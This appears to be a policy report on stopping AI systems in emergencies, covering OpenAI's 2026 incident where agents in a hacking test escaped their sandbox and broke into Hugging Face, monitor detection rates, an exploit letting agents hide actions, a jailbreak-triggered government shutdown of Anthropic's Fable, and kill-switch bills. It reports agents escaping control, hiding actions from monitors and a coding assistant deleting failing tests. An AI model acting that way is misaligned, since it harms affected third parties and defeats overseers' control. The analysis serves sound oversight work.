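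In August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the accompanying post it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is more candid because it implies that somebody had enough information to act.

By September, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, including by setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern. Escalation brings the problem to someone more senior, but it does not settle whether the engineer may act before that person responds. That question is more urgent while the agent is still running.

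*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that the AI industry's safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalation. There were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control, meaning that human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI, should trigger an emergency response. The report recommended well-defined escalation protocols, regular exercises, and protection for employees who report problems to the government.

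The frameworks do contain thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for the risk of losing control. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. The tiers help the company decide which protections a model needs before release. They are much less useful to an engineer who already knows what the model can do and must decide how to respond to something it has just done. Nuclear plants use emergency action levels for that kind of decision.

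People can disagree about what counts as a loss of control. OpenAI's framework includes a model "evading the controls of a model developer", which describes what happened in July fairly well. But OpenAI's August post treats loss of control as something more capable models might cause. If an emergency plan used "loss of control" as its trigger, staff could spend their 30 minutes debating whether the term applied. A trigger such as "an agent has reached the internet from an environment with no access" would avoid that debate.

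OpenAI is developing triggers of this sort, but its plan came 13 months after RAND's July 2025 finding and followed a serious incident. Shared triggers would also help when an incident involves several companies, as the July incident did.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has long had a designated official for such decisions. Under the editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 instead sent the plan for handling a newly dangerous model to internal councils for approval. Both documents predate the incidents of 2026, and their procedures suit decisions that a company can consider over days or weeks.

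Anthropic also relies on monitoring for faster decisions. According to Axios, the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 described a system that can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people. Stalling an action has an advantage over pausing a run half an hour later. If the action stays on hold until someone answers, it is delayed while the engineer sleeps, but the model can't use it to escape.

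A stop that depends on the monitor works only if the monitor detects the misbehaviour. Anthropic tested the monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. It missed 20 of them in every trial, caught eight in every trial, and caught the other 12 in some trials. On average, therefore, it caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. Still, more than half of such attacks would not trigger the stop, however clear the rules are about who may order it.

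Anthropic nevertheless argued in August that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The Next Web adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said the claim held only while its safety measures kept working. That condition is reasonable, but the test results suggest that the monitor might not detect when those measures stop working.

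### The people who can stop fastest

The people best placed to stop a model quickly usually lose something by doing so. A research team that pauses its own run loses the experiment, and an executive who pauses a whole family of models delays a product. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI has said it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the August pause looked genuine but expected its length and strength to depend partly on market pressure.

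OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads, and says it will not pass the cost on to customers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this as giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, so if that uses 30% of a company's computing power, monitoring adds 6% to the total. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing power goes to monitored inference.

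The expense of monitoring is easy to justify if the monitors work. Checking $1 million worth of inference costs about $200,000. If the possible harm is $200 million, that expense is justified when there is more than a 0.1% chance that the monitors will lead somebody to prevent it. But a company has to pay for monitoring every month, even if the harm never occurs, so it might cut monitoring first when under pressure to reduce costs.

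The conflict of interest is limited because the company also bears part of the harm its models cause. If its agents break into other firms' systems, it can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Someone who bore none of the losses from stopping a model might stop it too often, since the threshold for acting depends on both those losses and the harm from continuing.

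OpenAI's rule is to page the research team along with safety and security, which is sensible because researchers know best what their run is supposed to do. They should be able to stop the run on their own, but they should need a security engineer's agreement to clear the alarm and continue, because they lose the most from a pause. This would cause some needless pauses, mostly when the security engineer doesn't understand the experiment, but the researchers could resolve those by explaining it the next morning.

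### Board oversight and outside evaluators

Companies respond to accusations of self-interest partly by pointing to their boards. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has four members and a chair from outside the company, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee in 2024. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that the committee can halt releases, and that OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware to put safety ahead of financial considerations in such decisions. Kolter described the power as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

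He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has been effective, has had no reason to act or has been reluctant to do so. A yearly count of the releases it delayed would reveal few commercial secrets and be much better evidence than a description of its powers.

A power over releases would also have done little in July, because the model that was mainly responsible did its damage during internal tests and OpenAI never intended to release it. The committee's four members meet only from time to time and cannot run a shutdown, but they could have asked beforehand why the company had not switched on its monitors for those tests. A board is probably most useful for this kind of oversight.

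Outside evaluation is the other answer, and it has stronger evidence behind it. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found weaknesses, including an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. If the monitor detects nothing, nobody is paged and the 30 minutes never begin. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic had patched only some of them when Axios reported on the work in September.

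These findings show that outside evaluators can find flaws that a company's own staff have missed, but not that the company will stop a model when evaluators want it to, because they advise and the company decides. Letting evaluators stop runs themselves would be difficult, since they would need people on duty at all hours who understood each experiment. A smaller step would be to send them a copy of every severe alert, with the times when staff answered, decided and paused the run. They could then publish how often the company kept to its own 30-minute rule.

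## When a government orders a shutdown

Outside evaluators can advise an AI company to stop running a model, but a government may be able to order the company to do so. US agencies have long had that power over laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and both went offline worldwide within hours.

### Closing a biological laboratory

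A US laboratory may hold select agents only if the government has registered it. Under section 73.8 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Health and Human Services may suspend or revoke the registration if the laboratory breaks the rules, or if public health and safety require it. The laboratory must immediately stop using the agents that the order covers and secure them against theft, loss or release, so containment continues after the research stops.

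In July 2019, the CDC halted work with select agents at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its inspectors had found staff failing to follow containment procedures and problems with a new system for decontaminating wastewater. The institute had adopted that system after a flood damaged its steam plant. The Army said nothing dangerous had escaped. Some work resumed that November, and full operations returned in late March 2020.

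In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health stopped all research at its own high-containment facility on the same base and limited entry to essential staff. It called this a safety stand-down and blamed personnel problems among contract staff that had harmed the facility's safety culture. The announcement gave no date for reopening. As the owner, NIH could close the facility without suspending its registration. But a shutdown like this is harder to end than the one in 2019, because it is harder to verify that a safety culture has recovered than that a wastewater system works.

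### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and the government had not objected.

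Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. The times below are in US Eastern Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials, and at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
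| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| June 26 | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Public access to Fable returns |

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed permission to provide the models outside the United States, or to foreign nationals anywhere, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order Anthropic to switch anything off, but the company cut off everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

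A restriction on some users therefore became a shutdown for all users. An internet address usually shows which country someone is in, but not their citizenship. It is unclear whether officials knew that Anthropic had no way to carry out the narrower order. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking each company in advance which partial shutdowns it can carry out, and how quickly.

The ban on foreign employees could also have slowed the repair. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that a control on the model's weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A better order would have exempted the people working on the fix, under supervision if necessary.

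### Whether the danger justified it

The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak unlocked. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled a cyber weapon to operate. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A senior official complained of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the government had given no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

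Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found were simple and already known, and in later tests Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify them too. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

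The company ran these tests itself and had reason to want that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The government has not published evidence for its position.

A shutdown is harder to justify if attackers can do the same work with other models. Suppose attackers using Fable could cause $10 billion of damage, and a shutdown costs its users $100 million. By the formula in the section on alarms, a shutdown is worthwhile once the danger is about 1% likely. If attackers could do nine-tenths of that damage with other models, the shutdown prevents at most $1 billion, and the threshold rises to 9%. If they could do all of it with other models, shutting down Fable would prevent none of the damage, however likely the danger.

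The government's best answer is that a method that now finds minor flaws might later find serious ones, and that bypassing the safeguards on a model as capable as Fable could expose more than bypassing Haiku's. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the workaround had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Both claims cannot be right, and a few days of joint testing would probably have settled the question while Anthropic blocked the reported method.

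During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests from programmers. According to the company, Commerce Department testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The order therefore led to a fix, though the weakness it addressed may have been minor.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Agreed scores could serve the same purpose for jailbreaks as emergency action levels do at nuclear plants. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right.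 But a government should not let the developer alone assign the scores, because the developer loses most from a high one.

### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis was as doubtful as its factual basis. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but never so broadly.

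The argument for the government has roughly these steps:

1. A powerful AI model is technology that Commerce may control.
2. Letting a foreigner use the model releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner is an export.
4. Commerce may therefore require a licence before any foreigner uses the model.

The second step is the weakest. Someone who receives a copy of the weights has the technology, but a user who types a question gets only an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that answer as a release of the model. Commerce itself has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to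 remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But with enough work, anyone can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the export rules do not count giving a foreigner that version as a release.

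A second theory avoids this problem by treating particular answers as the technology, such as those that would help someone build a hacking tool. This theory might support a control on dangerous answers, but it fits the June order badly because Commerce restricted the two models as a whole. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet barred the nationals of every country.

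Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible but untested, and it remains untested. Legion, a Californian legal software company, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported that Legion had dropped its claims. An emergency order can therefore do all its damage before a judge rules on its legality, and a government that expects this has little reason to be careful about the law.

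### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with a bipartisan bill that would replace such improvisation. They introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The main provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to have a working switch and allow the government to order its use.

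The duty would fall on a company that offers others access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would also have to consider intermediate measures, such as slowing the system, removing a capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

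The power to order a stop depends on a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

| Covered incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| Conduct that its developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | None |
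| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would decide whether such an incident had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would have to check that it had and report to Congress.

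A company that thinks the order is a mistake would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued it, to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and failing to answer would count as a refusal. A decision could therefore come as late as a week after the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill gives these routes only to the company that receives the order, so a customer in Legion's position would need to find another way to challenge it.

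Under the bill, a company could be fined $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. Either fine would require notice and a chance to be heard. A $20 million fine is nearly 15 times the daily income of a company earning $500 million a year, but only about 15% of the daily income of one earning $50 billion. The biggest developers might be willing to pay that for a few days. A fine tied to revenue would be harder to treat as a business expense.

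The bill sets no minimum harm for loss of control and defines the term very broadly. If a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. DHS would then have legal grounds to act against the model over a common nuisance, and only the word "proportionate" would limit its response. An advantage of the broad definition is that officials could act on an early sign of trouble without waiting for ten deaths.

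### Would the bill have covered July's break-in?

Rep. Ted Lieu's office claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses both the June and July cases. The bill's definitions make this doubtful, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability.

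DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as something done in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to a controlled environment. It could also point out that the agents were still working on the task it had set them. A court might decide either way, though the exclusion makes little sense if it protects a test that has spread to another company's servers.

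The bill's revenue test could be a second obstacle. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, while one of the July models was unreleased. If each model had to earn $500 million in the previous year, even a released model would be exempt in its first year. The sponsors cannot want that. DHS could correct it, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of companies and technology. The department could not update the definition of an incident, so only Congress could fix the testing exclusion.

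The June case fits no better. Amazon's researchers had looked for a way past Fable's safeguards, which is close to the bill's definition of red-teaming. Nobody died, the model did not resist a shutdown, and it did what its user asked. Homeland Security could have required Anthropic to be able to suspend the accounts involved, but it would have struggled to find a covered incident to base an emergency order on.

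Even a perfect definition would not have stopped the break-in, because DHS would have depended on OpenAI to report it, and OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible only on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident. Agents working as fast as they did in July could take about 59,000 actions in that time. An AI company could hardly report every doubtful alert within the 15 minutes a nuclear plant is allowed, but it could report within an hour of ordering an emergency stop or finding that an agent had entered someone else's system.

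Congress could close the largest gap by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment. The exclusion would end once an agent reached a system whose owner had not agreed to take part. Companies could still provoke bad behaviour in a sandbox, which they need to do to study it.

As of November 26, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. If it failed, he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he would be among the leaders of a Democratic majority.

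### The FRONTIER Act and earlier intervention

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government act before an incident. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because this power covers development, it could probably apply to an unreleased model in a research cluster, where the July incident began. Using it would also depend on a prediction of risk, and the June dispute showed how far a government and a company can disagree about one.

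The bill would give officials more information on which to base the prediction. It would require companies training the most capable models to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the reviewers already knew the model, a dispute like the one over Fable might be resolved in hours instead of weeks.

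The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act is its effect on state law. As introduced, it would bar states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lieu objects to federal rules that stop states from setting stricter ones. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed on November 19 to keep state laws that offer stronger protection, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new text had followed. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct NIST to develop ways for organisations to track and control their agents. This would help responders identify which agents to stop, but it would not give anyone new powers to stop them.

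### The European Union, Britain, California and China

Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that developers of general-purpose AI models comply with their duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU did not design this power for the first hour of an emergency. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company and accept binding commitments instead.

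Article 93 probably would not have covered most of July's problem even if it had been in force, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission could act once such a model was on the market, but by then the company might have fixed it or the damage might be done.

European authorities have other powers that can work faster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Unlike Commerce's order in June, the Italian order covered users whom the company's systems could identify by location, so OpenAI could comply without cutting off anyone else.

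In Britain, a proposed amendment would address the shutdown of data centres. A power to shut them down could stop a model whose developer refused to help, but it would raise the same problems as cutting the electricity, including backup generators and the effect on innocent tenants. British ministers also have a general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary rules when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is insufficient. Those rules lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Nobody has tested this power on an AI system, but similar time limits would be useful in a law written for AI systems.

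California has concentrated on incident reporting. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law gives the state no general power to switch a model off. A governor's executive order can direct state agencies to prepare for an AI emergency, but it normally cannot give them lasting power over private companies without the legislature's authorization.

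China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks to monitor, but the legal powers are in other texts. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to deal with a major threat to public security. Under rules from 2023, regulators may also suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. These rules exempt organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

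| Power | Who decides | What the order can stop | Reaches unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | US homeland security secretary | Inference, user access or the whole system | Doubtful, and probably not during tests |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | US commerce secretary | Development | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Availability of a model in the EU | No, if used only for research before release |
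| China's 2023 rules | Chinese regulators | Public generative AI services | No |

Legislators seem to have assumed that a dangerous model would be a product that harms its customers. The July incident came from a research cluster, where three of the four powers would be weak or absent. Biological regulation has no such gap, because the select-agent rules apply to research whether or not the laboratory sells anything.

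### Whether a government should have a switch

The best argument for giving a government the power to shut down a model is its independence, since officials lose neither income nor an experiment when the model stops. But they may order too many shutdowns, especially if the public would blame them for a disaster but not notice needless shutdowns.

Speed is a weaker argument for a government switch. In June, access ended about four hours and 40 minutes after the letter arrived. That was much faster than a court case, and faster than anyone could expect to cut the power to a data centre whose operator refused to shut down. But agents working at July's pace would have taken about 760 actions in that time, and OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job in 35 seconds. A government switch is most useful when a company can stop a model but won't, or when an incident involves several companies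 and nobody is in charge.

Error is more likely when officials depend on other people's reports. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has weaknesses that need repair, and raises the question of whether the government will order a shutdown each time somebody finds one. Twenty reports in a year, each leading to a separate 18-day shutdown, would keep the model offline for 360 days. Officials need a way to sort reports before acting on them. In June they had a voluntary review process, which the White House had set up only ten days before the order, but no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was.

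The fear of political abuse is well founded in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a judge in California found in August that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation. A divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a related case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

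None of this proves that the June order was revenge. The report came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and the government lifted the controls in under three weeks. But an official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats, and a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not oppose the White House. Because Commerce kept its evidence secret, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a sincere mistake or a punishment. A company that suspects punishment may be slower to report its next incident.

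Customers bear much of the harm from a shutdown and have no say in it. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", but plaintiffs tend to use such strong terms, and its claim never came to a hearing. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could presumably have switched to one of them. The loss was probably worse for people defending computer systems with Mythos, which Anthropic considered better at finding flaws than any other tool. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that they should not read the order as deliberately aimed at Europe. That seems right, but a hospital in Lyon that relied on one of the models would still have lost access to it.

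The objections about error and abuse apply to the government's power to order a shutdown, and much less to a company's duty to build a switch. A company needs a working switch for its own emergencies, regardless of who else can order its use. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This shows support for the duty, but not how many people would trust a cabinet secretary with the power. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains unclear who would use such a power, what they would shut off and when they would be justified.

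A government should probably still have the power to order a shutdown, because a company may one day refuse to stop something that is hurting people. That power should be easier to use for a small stop than for a large one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the lack of proportionate remedies. In June, officials could have started by requiring Anthropic to block the reported method within a day.

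A short time limit would reduce the cost of mistaken shutdowns. If an 18-day shutdown costs $100 million and the cost builds up evenly, three days cost about $17 million. With $10 billion at stake, the probability of harm needed to justify a shutdown falls from about 1% to 0.17%, so officials could act on weaker evidence. To continue beyond three days, they would have to persuade a judge advised by independent technical experts. Three days is too short for many repairs, and a judge might wrongly let a dangerous model return. But under such a rule, the government would have had to produce its evidence about Fable by June 15.

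## Drills before an emergency and restart after it

A shutdown order from a government or an engineer fails if the switch is broken or nobody answers the phone. A written plan can look complete despite these problems. Staff learn whether the plan works by carrying it out, preferably in a drill before an emergency. They also need a plan for deciding when work may restart after a real shutdown.

### What a drill shows that a plan cannot

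A plan for stopping an AI model may name the switch, the person who uses it and a time limit. A drill shows whether the switch works, whether anyone can reach that person, and how long the stop takes. US emergency planners commonly use three kinds of exercise, which differ in how much of the response people actually carry out.

| Exercise | What people do | What an AI company might discover |
|---|---|---|
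| Tabletop | Talk through an invented emergency in a meeting room | Two managers each think the other one decides |
| Functional | Do their real jobs against the clock, while organisers simulate the equipment | The page goes to an engineer who left the team in spring |
| Full-scale | Do their jobs and operate the real equipment | The switch misses a job that nobody registered |

A tabletop exercise costs little and can cover events too dangerous to stage. It tests timing poorly, because participants say they would call a colleague and assume the colleague picks up. A full-scale exercise tests nearly everything, but switching off a model that a hospital relies on could hurt patients. The hospital could instead work without the model for an hour while keeping it available.

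US laboratories that hold select agents must run a drill or exercise at least once a year and review their emergency plan after each one. The rule does not specify the type of drill or exercise. Nuclear plants hold an exercise with state and local authorities every two years, and smaller drills in between. They must vary the scenarios over eight years and include one with little or no release of radiation. Including that scenario is useful because staff who know that every exercise ends in a general emergency might declare one without reading the instruments.

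The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tracks how often a plant classifies an emergency, notifies the authorities and recommends protective measures correctly and on time, in drills and real events. A plant that falls below 90% over two years gets closer supervision. An AI company could track how often it meets its own 30-minute rule in the same way.

A few successful drills prove less than people tend to think. If a stop fails with probability p, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is

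1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a yearly drill succeeds ten times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 consecutive successes, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. A laboratory could never hold that many full exercises, but an AI company could start a harmless job every day, order it stopped and reach 299 in ten months. The company would need to vary the conditions, because routine daily tests would be weak evidence that a stop would work during a network failure.

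Before its outage of October 2021, Facebook had long practised for failures by deliberately taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never practised losing the network that connects its data centres, which was what failed. The drills still helped with the restart, because staff had learned from them how to bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and Facebook's account of the outage says that reversing the drop suddenly could have endangered the electrical systems.

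AI companies have published little about shutdown drills, although RAND recommended regular exercises in 2025. OpenAI's replay of the July incident tested the alarm, and the company's 35-second figure describes the switch, but neither shows how long people take between the alarm and the switch. The closest thing to a test of the whole process was the real incident in September, when a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the run was still going at that point but does not give a time for the stop, which a drill would record.

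According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI's guidelines of September 28 call for a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company could easily test this in a drill by telling the engineer on duty to ignore an alert. If drills are a surprise, engineers may respond more slowly to alerts they suspect are only drills. The company can limit this by revealing that an alert was a drill only after the run has stopped.

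### Why restarting needs a more senior decision

Restart authority is the right to approve resuming work after a stop. It should be held at a higher level than the authority to stop because it requires wider knowledge. An engineer can see that an agent has reached the internet and end the run. Restarting it safely requires knowing that the cause is gone, and other teams may have some of the necessary information, as one did when OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7.

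How long the stop should last depends on what further checks might find. Let q be the chance that the cause is still there, g the chance that another day of checks would find it if it is, H the harm it would do after a restart, and D the cost of a day's delay. Another day of checks is worthwhile when

g × q × H > D.

If $200 million is at stake, each day of delay costs $1 million, and each day's checks find half of the remaining faults, staff should keep checking until q, the probability that a fault remains, falls below 1%. If the checks find nothing, that takes four days when q starts at 10% and seven days when it starts at 50%.

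On this reasoning, nobody can fix the right length for a pause in advance. The Next Web reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about the company's August pause. She said a pause should give a laboratory time to meet a safety standard, which a fixed delay does not do. People who want to resume may lower the standard. A company can guard against this by writing down, before anyone sees the results, which tests the system has to pass.

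### A reactor's review after a trip

On February 22, 1983, an operator at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey tripped Unit 1 by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic system sent its own signal. The rods fell, and staff later restarted the reactor without noticing that the automatic trip had failed. Three days later it failed again because a stuck part in each of the two circuit breakers kept them closed. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal. Investigators then checked the computer records from February 22 and found the same failure.

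The staff had confirmed that the reactor was shut down, but not that the shutdown system had worked. In July 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked US plants to show that they had a proper procedure for reviewing trips. In outline, the review goes like this:

1. Staff reconstruct the sequence of events from the plant's recorders.
2. They find out what caused the trip.
3. They compare how the safety equipment behaved with how it should have behaved, and repair and test whatever did not work.
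4. Someone whom the procedure names, with stated qualifications, decides whether the plant may restart.
5. If the cause remains uncertain, an independent group such as the plant's review committee has to consider the case before anyone authorises a restart.

The commission also asked for guidelines on preserving physical evidence, including software, so that others could check the analysis.

The third step is the easiest to skip when a stop seems to have worked. After stopping a job through a central switch, an AI company should check that every inference engine refused the job's requests within the time limit. If a researcher ended the job by hand in the same minute, the stop could look successful even though the switch had failed, as happened at Salem.

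### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI began stopping work well before it announced a pause. On July 20 it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The pause it announced on August 18 concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

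| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The July break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | A model in training reached an outside chatbot on September 20 |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and internal inference of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, but until August 28 for the largest run | 11 days, ending on October 1 |
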